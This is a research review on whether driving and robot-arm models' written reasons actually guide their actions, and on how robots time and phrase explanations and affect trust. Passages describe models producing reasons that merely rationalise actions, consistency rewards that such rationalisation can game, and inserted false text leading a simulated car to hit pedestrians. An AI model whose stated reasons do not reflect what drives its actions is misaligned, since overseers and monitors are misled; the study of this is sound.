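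### Editing a model's own reasons

In October 2026, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST tested four such driving models without retraining them. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, they let each model write its reasons, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version, keeping the images and motion data the same. They argue that Song and colleagues never changed the meaning of a finished model's reasons, although the swapped decisions were a test of that kind.

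| Edit | What the researchers did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | Replaced the text with meaningless symbols of the same length | A sentence about keeping to the lane becomes a row of full stops |
| Mistake | Had a language model rewrite the decision | Nudging left past a truck becomes nudging right |
| Negation | Reversed the decision with a fixed template | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the path is clear |
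| Swap | Inserted a decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to follow a car |
| Deletion | Removed the text | The model plans from an empty string |

A network may react to any change in wording, even a harmless one. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

*d*_T(*s*) = D(*a*_T(*s*), *a*_self(*s*))

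Δ_T(*s*) = *d*_T(*s*) − *d*_paraphrase(*s*)

Here *s* is a scene and T is an edit. The model plans the path *a*_self from its own text and the path *a*_T after the edit. D is the average distance between matching waypoints on the two paths. Δ_T is how much further the edit moves the path than a paraphrase does.

To judge whether a shift is large, the researchers compared it with the shift caused by blanking the same model's cameras. As an invented example, suppose a mistake moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, so the change in meaning accounts for 0.6 metres. If blanking the cameras moves the path by 3 metres, the change in meaning has 20% of that effect (0.6 ÷ 3).

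The next table gives the real results in this form, calculated from the average shifts that Manalu and colleagues report. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV, and ran each test three times.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
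| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |

AutoVLA needs some text to plan its usual path, but the meaning of that text matters much less. Removing its reasons changed the path far more than replacing its decision with one from another scene. ORION showed the same pattern with smaller shifts, and a mistake in its text affected the path no more than a paraphrase did. This may be because its planner receives a compressed signal from the language model rather than the written words.

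Alpamayo-R1 reacted to mistakes but barely to swaps or negations, although all three edits change the decision. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three. The two Alpamayo models share an architecture, so the later reinforcement learning may have strengthened the connection, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving. This seems right for AutoVLA and ORION, but for Alpamayo 1.5 the conclusion depends on the comparison with blanked cameras, which is an extreme standard. A mistake in its reasoning text moved the last waypoint an average of 2.1 metres further than a paraphrase did. If that difference were entirely sideways, it would exceed the width of a typical car.

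### Removing the object a model named

Manalu and colleagues also tested the reasons by changing the scene. If a model wrote that it was steering around a truck, for example, they erased the truck from the camera images with an editing program and ran the model again. They checked the edited images by hand and kept 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

None of the new texts mentioned the missing object, so the models' reasons depend on the camera images. But the new path didn't always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle coming from the right, but its path hardly changed. Manalu and colleagues don't report how often the path and reason didn't match.

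They counted how often the direction in the models' unedited text matched the side on which the planned path ended, using only scenes in which the text committed the car to the left or the right.

| Model and dataset | Direction matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

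The Alpamayo results look no better than chance, but this may be partly due to how they were measured. On a road that bends left, a car that nudges right within its lane still ends up to the left of its original heading. Yu and colleagues found that a curve can look like a lane change in raw coordinates, so they compared each path with the lane on a map. Without that correction, the 46% could understate the accuracy of Alpamayo's text.

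AutoVLA's written reasons predicted the car's direction about nine times out of ten, yet changing their meaning had little effect on the car's path. Someone watching it drive could easily conclude from how often the reasons fit that they were guiding the car.

### Stronger effects in a simulator

Other tests of Alpamayo 1.5 give different impressions of how much its text matters. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from the ride-hailing company Uber, tested it on simulated streets and inserted text about obstacles that weren't there. On an empty road, text about a stopped car made Alpamayo 1.5 brake enough to be 20 metres behind its normal position after 5.9 seconds. Text that called for acceleration made it plan to go slightly further.

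The text could also override what the cameras showed. When the researchers kept inserting text describing the road as clear, the simulated car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, and one in the middle of the road in three of four. It stopped for all of these pedestrians when it used its own text. But the inserted text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text has more influence when an obstacle is harder to see.

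ORION, by contrast, slowed down when the researchers inserted one of its own texts throughout a drive, shortening its planned path at 81.9% of steps. The same words in random order shortened the path at 81.4% of steps, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it at 90.4%. The text therefore affected ORION's driving, but evidently not through its meaning.

At the other extreme, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) includes a scene in which contradictory reasons did not change Alpamayo 1.5's path. It is only one scene, and an obvious obstacle could produce the same result. Nguyen and colleagues probably overestimate the effect on real roads. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real video, so the artificial images may have weakened its vision and made it rely more on the text. The KAIST figures come from real driving and are a better guide to typical effects.

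### Rewarding reasons that fit together

Foutter and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, tried to train a model whose reasons would be more faithful. They first checked whether ordinary reinforcement learning already made the reasons more faithful. For 200 driving samples, an annotator compared the reasons Alpamayo gave before and after reinforcement learning, judging whether they had changed and whether they fitted the scene.

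Rewarding good driving did not reliably produce good reasons. The sideways accuracy of the path improved most reliably when the reasons also improved. But the path often got better when both versions of the text were wrong about the scene, and sometimes when the earlier text was better.

The team then defined what a fully faithful model would do. Their model writes in stages: it describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, and names a decision such as "turn right". The path comes last. The model is mechanistically faithful if the path depends on the images only through these stages. In symbols, for any stage *k*,

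*p*(*a* | do(*z*_k = *z*′_k), *o*, *z*_<k) = E[*p*(*a* | *z*_K)]

Here *o* is what the model observes, *a* is the path, *z*_<k is the text before stage *k*, and *z*_K is the final decision. "Do" means that a researcher overwrites stage *k* with *z*′_k, and E averages over the later stages that the model could write after the change. For example, if someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right even if the images would have led it to stay in its lane.

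Few useful driving models could meet this definition completely. The words "turn right" don't specify how sharp the corner is, so a car that steered using only that decision would soon leave the road. The definition makes more sense as an ideal that a model can approach, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

Testing for mechanistic faithfulness requires repeatedly overwriting the text, which is impractical during training. Foutter and colleagues instead check whether the two items in each of five pairs agree. They trained a smaller model, Pinocchio, for this on 40,000 examples labelled by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pinocchio was correct on 87% of test cases. They then used its outputs as a reward, together with a reward for accurate driving.

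The table shows how often the resulting models passed each check on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany. The middle column is for a method similar to Alpamayo-R1's, in which a vision-language model compares the driving model's reasons with expert ones.

| Check | Reward for driving only | Reward for expert-like reasons | Reward from Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene description fits the image | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
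| Justification fits the scene description | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Decision fits the justification | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path fits the decision | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path fits the justification | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Everything fits | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

Foutter and colleagues summarise this as an improvement in faithfulness of 4% and 18% over the two alternatives, where the figures are percentage points and measure consistency. Pinocchio helped most with matching the path to the text, but the middle method was better at describing the scene. The average distance from the human driver's path was 4.32 metres with Pinocchio and 4.17 metres when the reward was for driving only. Gemini also scored the final results, so any errors in its judgements of consistency could have affected both the training and the test.

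In a final experiment, the team used an image generator to add dangers such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars to 66 scenes. The Pinocchio-trained model recognised the danger and responded because of it in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The claim that it was 1.6 times as responsive to rare events comes from these figures. But both models failed in more than 90% of scenes, and the difference between them, about five scenes against three, could easily be due to chance.

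### Why matching text can still be unfaithful

Under the team's strict definition, a faithful model would pass all five checks if the judge made no mistakes. But a model could also pass all five without being faithful. Suppose the image of a red light leads separately to the sentence "stop for the red light" and to a path that brakes. The two will match on every drive, but the car would have braked without the sentence. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this, and call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

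AutoVLA and ORION seem to be real examples of this. In the Uber tests, ORION's text matched its changes in speed more often than Alpamayo 1.5's did in many situations, even though shuffled words worked just as well. Comparing only the text with the movement would have made ORION look more faithful than Alpamayo 1.5.

A reward for consistency has a related weakness, because a model can earn it either by changing its movements to suit its reasons or by writing reasons that suit the movements it was going to make anyway. The second would be rationalisation, and it would pass all five checks. *Do What You Say* (2025) defines the "faithfulness gap" in robot arms as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical result. A robot could also close that gap without using the written plan to choose its movements.

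Checking whether a model's text matches its path can still help warn of danger. Yu and colleagues examined 150 pairs of texts and paths from Alpamayo 1.5. They judged 50 of the texts unreliable, mostly because the images didn't support their claims, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. About 27% of these mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the matching ones. A safety monitor could therefore raise an alarm when the text and path disagree, without knowing whether the text influenced the path.

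### Objections to editing the text

Edited text may be unlike anything in the network's training data. A sentence about a clear road normally comes with images of a clear road, so pairing it with an image of a pedestrian could confuse the network. The result might then reveal little about how the network uses its own sentences. ORION's reaction to the repeated word "depicts" shows how strangely a network can respond to unusual input.

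Manalu and colleagues' paraphrases only partly deal with this, because they control for changes in wording but not for the conflict between a mistake and the scene. A small response to a mistake could even be a good sign, since a car should not drive on because of a false sentence when its cameras show someone in the road.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, use a gentler method, in which a separate program predicts whether Alpamayo 1.5's unfinished sentence will be wrong. If so, the program steers the model towards better words, choosing each from the ten the model was most likely to write next. The share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and in 300 difficult simulated drives the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Only the model's text had changed, so this is good evidence that the text affects how Alpamayo 1.5 drives, at least in hard situations.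 Over all 888 drives, however, the fall in collisions was not statistically significant.

The second objection is that a reason can matter even when removing it would not change the action. If a driver stops because the light is red and a pedestrian is crossing, either reason alone would be enough, so it would be wrong to conclude that neither mattered just because the driver still stops when one is removed. A model's text and images can overlap in the same way. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text changed its path no more than paraphrasing the text did, but false text changed the path considerably. When the text is correct, the images alone may be enough to produce the same path.

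A small effect therefore doesn't prove that a model's reasons have no influence on its driving, and a large effect from false text doesn't prove that the model needed true text on an ordinary drive. The evidence is strongest when several kinds of test agree, as they do for ORION.

### The same question for robot arms

DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, generates a short description of the scene and its next goal, then outputs ten small movements. Karnik and colleagues corrected this text with the same method they used for Alpamayo. The accuracy of statements about whether the arm was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the model's success rate over 1,509 simulated tasks stayed at about 78%.

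They then replaced the text altogether in 100 tasks.

| Text the model received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own, with the intended action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The text affected the movements, since the gripper's commands changed about a fifth of the time, but the changes had no clear relation to the text's meaning. When the model's own text mentioned grasping or releasing something, the fingers moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and stayed still in the rest. Staying still may often be reasonable, because the arm might not have reached the object yet, but the opposite movements are harder to explain.

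Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, got a very different result from the same model. They tested it in a scene where it could identify which of ten tasks to do only from language. When they gave it instructions that named the wrong object, its success rate fell sharply. When they also supplied the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction, the rate rose by 47.8 percentage points, more than half of the drop.

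The two results are compatible if DeepThinkVLA relies on its written reasoning mainly when it lacks the information elsewhere. It can do the task without that reasoning when the instruction is correct and it has a clear view of the table, but when the instruction is wrong, the reasoning is its only source for the right goal. An operator who corrects the robot's reasoning could therefore rescue some tasks and have no effect on others.

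## Explaining while the robot is working: time, attention and changing plans

An operator who wants to correct a robot's reasoning has to read or hear it before the robot finishes moving. People speak at roughly 2.5 words a second, so a 20-word sentence takes about eight seconds to say. In that time, a robot moving at 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace, covers about 12 metres. If the sentence is about an obstacle five metres ahead, the robot will have passed the obstacle before the sentence ends.

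The table applies the same sums to some of the longer explanations that robots can give.

| Explanation | Words | Time to say it | Distance the robot covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short warning | 8 | 3.2 seconds | 4.8 metres |
| One full sentence | 20 | 8 seconds | 12 metres |
| The parcel plan with its reasons, in PlanVerb's style | 61 | 24 seconds | 37 metres |
| A CoBot's most detailed route description | 104 | 42 seconds | 62 metres |

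### Where the time goes

Before a robot can speak, its software has to detect an event, choose what to mention, put it into words and send the words to the listener. Each stage adds some delay.

Detection can be slow because a program may check for changes only at intervals. Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, built a robot guide dog that passes information about its surroundings to a language model every two or three seconds. If a person steps into the corridor just after one of these calls, the robot won't mention them until the next call.

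The time it takes to choose the content depends on the method. Korpan and colleagues' program takes milliseconds to pick which Advisors to mention, while model reconciliation can take minutes or hours. Templates then produce the wording almost instantly. A language model takes longer, but the delay may be too short to matter. NVIDIA reported a delay of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 in road tests, during which a robot at walking pace would move 15 centimetres.

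Sending the words takes almost no time if the robot is in the same room, but underwater it can be the slowest stage. *Explainable reasoning for remote autonomous agents* lists limited bandwidth among the main difficulties of supervising such robots. Radio waves hardly travel through seawater, so the vehicles usually send messages as sound. Acoustic modems carry from under 100 bits per second, in their slowest and most robust modes, to several thousand. A 20-word sentence of about 120 characters, or 960 bits, takes 12 seconds to send at 80 bits per second and a fifth of a second at 5,000. The sound takes another two seconds to reach a ship three kilometres away.

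A vehicle can avoid most of this delay if the ship's computer stores the templates, because it then only has to send a code for the event and perhaps a position, instead of full sentences. Four bytes would take 0.4 seconds even at 80 bits per second. This suits a template system such as MIRIAM, but a language model on the ship couldn't use details that the vehicle never sent.

A robot's explanation also has to be spoken where the listener can hear it. Zhao, Duggi and Yuan (2026), in *Bridging the Awareness Gap*, consider a home robot that fetches objects from another room while a second robot stays with the user and reports what the first is doing.

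When a robot is nearby, listening to its explanation usually takes longer than all the other stages together. Designers can keep sentences short and put the most informative part first, as Persiani and Hellström did with plan steps, so that a listener can act before the sentence ends. Some research on explanations avoids the problem. The players who supplied the 2019 Frogger comments, for example, had a ten-second pause after every move.

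### Narration, alerts and answers

A robot can narrate constantly, speak only when something important happens, or wait for a question. Constant narration requires the least effort from the listener, who doesn't have to notice anything or ask. *What robots want?* describes a robot that narrates this way, speaking its reasoning aloud while working with a partner.

The Muttering Robot also narrates constantly, but it describes a reactive plan. A reactive plan is a set of possible goals, called drives, each with a priority and a condition that activates it, rather than a sequence of steps like the plans in earlier sections. The robot R5, a small tracked vehicle that looks for people, has six drives. For example, it roams whenever it isn't sleeping, but if its sensors detect a nearby obstacle, a higher-priority drive makes it reverse and turn. The planning software reports each part of the plan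 as it starts, succeeds or fails, so a program can describe the robot's actual decisions as they happen.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, first displayed these decisions on a screen. They showed 45 people a five-minute video of R5. About half also saw a diagram of the robot's drives that highlighted whichever was active. Participants described in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who didn't know which video each person had seen marked the answers.

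| | Robot only | Robot and diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the description, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% |
| Thought the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% |

The diagram greatly improved people's descriptions (p = 0.0065), but hardly changed how many thought they understood the robot. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson then repeated the test with 55 adults who watched R5 live at a science centre in Bristol. They switched the screen on for some periods and off for others, and the diagram again made descriptions significantly more accurate.

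A screen isn't always practical, so Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, tested speech as an alternative. People who heard the robot announce its choice of behaviour understood it significantly better, and the improvement was comparable to that from the screen. Speech had no significant effect on how people felt about the robot, though it may have made their feelings slightly more positive.

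In *Using Other Minds* (2018), Wortham's thesis on both the screen and the speech, people's mental models were still at most 59% accurate in every experiment. Hearing the robot talk also made people who watched it on video much more confident that they understood it. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones, even though this robot was describing its real decisions.

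Speech has another disadvantage for a robot that switches quickly between drives. A diagram can show all six drives at once, and people can look at it whenever they like, but a spoken comment describes one drive and is heard only once. One of R5's drives makes it scan ahead whenever it is moving and not already scanning. If the robot announced this every time, it would have little time to say anything else, so a muttering robot needs rules about what to leave out.

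Alerts demand much less attention than constant narration, but the program has to recognise which events matter. RONAR's search for key events missed many of the robot's failures. A missed event is probably more harmful with alerts, because a user who expects them will take silence to mean that everything is fine.

MIRIAM answers on request, so the operator chooses when to get an explanation. The delay includes the time the operator takes to notice something odd and type a question. This works for a vehicle spiralling slowly to the surface, but it would not help a blind person following a robot towards a chair, because they can't ask about a chair they don't know is there.

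Alerts plus answers on request seem best for an operator watching several vehicles. Someone walking with a guide robot needs something closer to narration, because each comment may affect their next step.

### Noise and attention

Sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but it isn't always the better choice. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) compares visual feedback with speech and other sounds in shared autonomy, where a person and a program control a robot together. Participants rated the visual feedback significantly more helpful for understanding the robot's plan, and trusted the robot more when they had it. These are people's own ratings, whereas the Bath experiments scored what people had understood. But Wortham and Rogers compared their results for robot speech with those from an earlier screen experiment, so we can't tell from either study which form teaches people more.

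In *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026), older participants tried to interpret a companion robot that communicates through a display and sounds but doesn't speak. After two rounds, participants who had both the display and the sounds rated the robot's ease of understanding at 8.2 on average. The average was 8.4 for those without the sounds and 5.6 for those without the display. The sounds seem to have added little for people who could see the display.

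A robot's noise can also drown out its speech. In *How People with Expressive Aphasia Interact with and Perceive a Social Robot*, people with a language disorder practised speaking with a humanoid robot that gestured as it talked. Six of them (55%) mentioned that the noise of its moving arms made the robot harder to understand, and one asked it, in effect, to stop waving its arms. *Robots Have Been Seen and Not Heard* (2024) reports that 182 people watched robots on video and that the sounds of the machinery gave them a worse impression of the robots. Making a robot speak louder would solve only part of this problem and would disturb people nearby.

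*Should robots display what they hear?* describes research on a medical robot that told people what it was about to do, for example "I am going to come closer now". These announcements made people more comfortable and increased their trust. In later work on the same robot, however, a researcher warned that revealing its real capabilities and processing could hinder the interaction. People can prepare for a movement if they are told about it first, but even a clear report on how the robot processed their last sentence may only interrupt the conversation.

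### What happens when the plan changes

A robot may have to change a plan it has already explained. It can replan, computing a new plan from its current situation, or repair the old plan by adding steps or changing those that no longer work. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that describes both kinds of change to the operator of an underwater vehicle.

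The original plan has 16 actions, in which the vehicle maps an underwater structure, inspects some rocks, turns a valve and travels to a safe position. The program summarises the plan, then reports on each action. When the planner sends out an action, the program generates a sentence such as "AUV is moving from point0 to point10" (AUV stands for autonomous underwater vehicle). It then reports whether the action was achieved or cancelled.

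A separate monitoring program checks for failures. If it detects a water leak, it removes the statement "the hardware is stable" from the planner's description of the vehicle. Turning a valve requires stable hardware, so the old plan no longer works. The planner cancels the current action and looks for a plan that repairs the vehicle before returning to the unfinished goals. Meanwhile, the verbalisation program gets the type of failure, its details and its level of risk from the monitor and puts them into a template.

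The published example contains two failures.

| | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| What the vehicle was doing | Mapping the area between points 13 and 14 | Travelling to point 27 |
| What the program withdraws | The mapping action | The journey |
| Reason it gives | A localisation error, with standard risk | A water leak, with high risk |
| What it announces next | The vehicle is finding its position again | The vehicle is going to the surface |
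| What happens after that | Mapping continues | The vehicle contacts its base, undergoes repairs and returns to point 27 |

After both failures, the program also announces, "Alternative plan is being devised." Its reasons are faithful in an important respect, because they come from the same report that made the planner change the plan, whereas MIRIAM has to infer a reason from an expert's account. But the program reports the leak and the cancellation without saying that the vehicle needs stable hardware to carry on. An expert can fill this in, while a new operator might wonder whether the leak is so serious that the vehicle is abandoning the mission.

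The program withdraws only the action in progress. An operator who heard the original plan also expects the vehicle to inspect rocks and turn a valve, and can't tell from the cancellation whether it still will. In the example it does both, but the program describes each step of the new plan only as it begins. A sentence such as "I will still inspect the rocks and turn the valve, after a repair at the surface" would immediately answer the operator's most likely question.

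The vehicle's planning model also delays failure reports, because it lets the vehicle send them to the base only at the surface. If there is no other link, the operator will learn about the leak only after the vehicle has abandoned its journey and surfaced.

### How an explanation becomes false

Not every sentence needs correcting when a plan changes. Suppose the parcel robot has explained its plan, and the office then cancels the delivery.

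- "I took the parcel from the mail room" is still true, because it describes a past event.
- "I will leave the parcel at the office" is now false.
- "I took the parcel so that I could put it down in the office" is still the right reason for what the robot did, but it is now a poor guide to where the parcel will go.

A comparison can become false even if the robot keeps to its plan. "The bridge is the shortest way" is true while the hallway on CoBot-2's route is blocked, but becomes false when someone clears it.

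Reports of past events can also be wrong. In Gavriilidis and colleagues' example, the vehicle loses its position while mapping, which shows up when it creates several maps of the same structure. By then, the program may have announced that earlier sections were complete. If the vehicle was already lost, some of those reports were wrong, but the program continues with the next section without going back to correct them.

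A program could deal with this by storing each explanation with the facts and steps it depends on. The sentence about the parcel depends on a causal link from taking it to putting it down in the office. If the new plan lacks that link, the program can find every sentence that depended on it and correct those the listener might still act on. The program would also need to track how much of each sentence the listener had heard, since a plan can change in the middle of an eight-second explanation. In that case the robot should probably stop talking and give the correction first.

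### A guide dog that explains its turns

Young and colleagues tested explanations on people who were walking with a robot guide dog, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with a rigid handle and a loudspeaker. An object detector finds obstacles in the camera images and estimates their distance and direction, and a planner supplies the path ahead. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, turns this information into comments of no more than eight words, which the robot speaks.

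Twelve people took part, but only two were blind or visually impaired. The other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Each person made six trips, two for each version of the comments, along an indoor corridor with chairs, turns and passing pedestrians. After each trip, they rated their trust in the robot and their satisfaction with its explanations on five-point scales.

| Version | What the language model receives | Camera frames for each comment | Time between comments | Average satisfaction |
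|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obstacles | 1 | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| 2 | Obstacles and planned path | 1 | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| 3 | Obstacles and planned path | 4 | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

Young and colleagues conclude that combining obstacles with the planned path works best. The second version had the highest satisfaction, but its lead over the first was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The third version also included the path but scored no better than the first. The only clear difference in overall satisfaction was between the second and third versions, which received the same types of information. The study is therefore better evidence against making too many comments than for including the path. Trust was also higher with the second version than with the third (3.81 against 3.49), but not significantly so after correction.

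The frequent comments may have been unpopular partly because the robot couldn't finish them in time. At 2.5 words a second, eight words take 3.2 seconds, which is longer than the gap between comments in any version. One sample comment from the second version, "Clear path ahead. Chair left 1.7m away. Continue forward.", is 12 words when read aloud and takes almost five seconds. Young and colleagues don't explain what the robot did when a new comment was ready before the last one had ended. If it queued them, each would describe a place further behind the walker. The third version also combined four camera frames instead of one, so timing may not account for the whole difference.

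Some of the sighted participants complained of too many comments, but the two with impaired vision did not. Young and colleagues suggest that these two needed frequent updates to keep track of an unfamiliar place. The two also liked to hear about an obstacle twice, once from a distance and again when it was near. One of them preferred words such as "near" to exact distances, which are hard to picture while walking, whereas two sighted participants wanted the numbers. Two people are too few to establish what blind users want, but their responses are a good reason not to decide how often a robot should speak by testing it on sighted people in masks.

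Satisfaction and trust were very strongly correlated (r = 0.949). However, participants rated both at the same time, and some of the trust questions asked how well the robot communicated, so the two scales partly measured the same thing. The correlation therefore doesn't show that better explanations would make people trust the robot more.

Both participants with impaired vision also said they trusted the robot because it sounded definite. One said that "it wasn't guessing". But with the second and third versions, the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. The detector also missed walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. A listener who can't see the corridor can't tell whether a definite comment is right.

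Young and colleagues do not identify the cause of the false turns, though they mention that the robot sometimes misjudged its position. The instructions to the language model may also be a cause. These include the next few metres of the path, which the planner keeps updating, and the original route from start to finish, which stays fixed. If the robot leaves that route to avoid a pedestrian, the model receives an outdated route alongside the current path.

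### Live robots, videos and simulations

Most of the research on explanations has not involved a listener, a moving robot and a real delay all at once.

| Study | What participants experienced | What determined when each message came |
|---|---|---|
| Robot guide dog (Young and colleagues) | Live walks | A program, at fixed intervals |
| R5 with a screen (Wortham and colleagues) | A video or a live robot | The robot's own planner |
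| MIRIAM (Chiyah Garcia and colleagues) | Videos of missions | The recorded questions and answers |
| PlanVerb (Canal and colleagues) | Written accounts | The reader's own pace |
| Underwater replanning (Gavriilidis and colleagues) | No participants | The vehicle's planner |

Gavriilidis and colleagues installed their software on a real vehicle and had it map an underwater structure. But the test site had no rocks to inspect or valve to turn, so the example with two failures comes from the simulated mission. No operator has judged whether the cancellations make sense or come soon enough.

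A study with a live robot may still not test timing realistically. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) describes an online survey with videos of 5 to 20 seconds, followed by sessions with a real robot. In the live sessions, an experimenter steered the robot with a handheld controller and triggered its messages. In one scenario, a pedestrian and the robot approached each other, and the experimenter stopped the robot to signal a turn as their paths met. This setup can show whether people understand the signal, but not whether the robot's own software would have detected the pedestrian and sent the signal in time.

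People who watch a video also have nothing else to do. They can't walk into anything, and they hear the robot's voice without motor noise unless the researchers add it. Such tests are reasonable for comparing wordings, but they probably underestimate the problems that a long or badly timed explanation causes.

The guide dog study comes closest to real use, because the planner updated its path while people held the handle and walked. Several participants said that hearing about an obstacle and then a direction helped them prepare for the next movement. But participants gave their ratings after each walk, and Young and colleagues did not measure how long each comment took to generate or whether it ended before the turn it described. To find out, they would need to record when the planner changed the path, when the robot spoke and when the person began to respond.

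## How explanations change people's understanding and trust

The satisfaction and trust ratings from the guide dog study don't show whether the walkers knew what the robot would do next or were right to follow it. An explanation can please people without improving their understanding or their choices, so it matters which of these a study measured.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What a good result leaves open |
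|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how clear, helpful or likeable an explanation is | Whether the explanation is true |
| Stated trust | A questionnaire, or one question repeated during a task | Whether the system deserves the trust |
| Prediction | People predict what the system will do in a new situation, and researchers check | Whether they know how the system works |
| Quality of decisions | People accept or reject the system's advice, and researchers score their choices | Whether the explanation is faithful |

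The Frogger and underwater studies relied on people's ratings, while PlanVerb's readers could find the answers to their questions in the text. A test of prediction has to ask about situations people haven't already seen. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), for instance, participants watch a robot's route in sample environments and then predict its route in an unfamiliar one.

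*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. The two can diverge. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that shows the evidence for a language model's claims. People who used the tool said they trusted the model less but did not rely on it significantly less. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued the explanations and spent time looking at them, but the explanations did not significantly change how often they accepted the AI's recommendations.

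More trust isn't always better. An operator who accepts every recommendation from a system that is right nine times in ten will usually be right, but will never catch an error. Appropriate trust means accepting advice more often when the system is right and less often when it is wrong. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance warrants. To distinguish appropriate trust from overtrust, researchers have to include cases in which the system is wrong and count the accepted errors separately.

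### Regaining trust after a refusal or a failure

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Some fires needed both of them. Halfway through, the robot refused a call for help because it was leading someone out of the building, which the player couldn't see. Half the players read only "I'm busy," while the others read that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions, the robot came to help 30 seconds later. Players regularly rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 during the game.

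| Average trust | "I'm busy." | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The reason did little to prevent the initial drop, but players who had read it regained almost all their trust, and the difference at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Players also filled in a longer questionnaire before and after the game, and its results are less clear. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the reason and by 5.79 with it. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the fall without the reason was significant, but the two falls are nearly the same size.

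"I'm busy" is also rather curt, so some of the benefit may have come from politeness. The game did not measure whether trust improved players' decisions, because they had to use the robot for some fires whether they trusted it or not.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, did record a choice. In a simulated hospital, participants decided for each of 60 deliveries whether to let a robot take the medicine or to steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time on its own. After a failure, it gave one of four kinds of message:

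- a short explanation, such as that it had mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation, such as that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and a member of staff had cleaned the lens
- an apology and a promise to do better
- a denial, such as that someone had given it the wrong room information

The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices of 16 people. The model treats a person's trust as either high or low and estimates how likely it is to change after each event.

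| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then an apology and a promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |

Short explanations helped maintain high trust but did not repair low trust. Long ones sometimes repaired it, though only half as often as a successful delivery did. These estimates rest on little data. Sixteen people made 960 choices in total, so there were probably no more than about 240 failures across the four messages. The long explanations also differed from the short ones in content, because they claimed that someone had fixed the fault or was fixing it.

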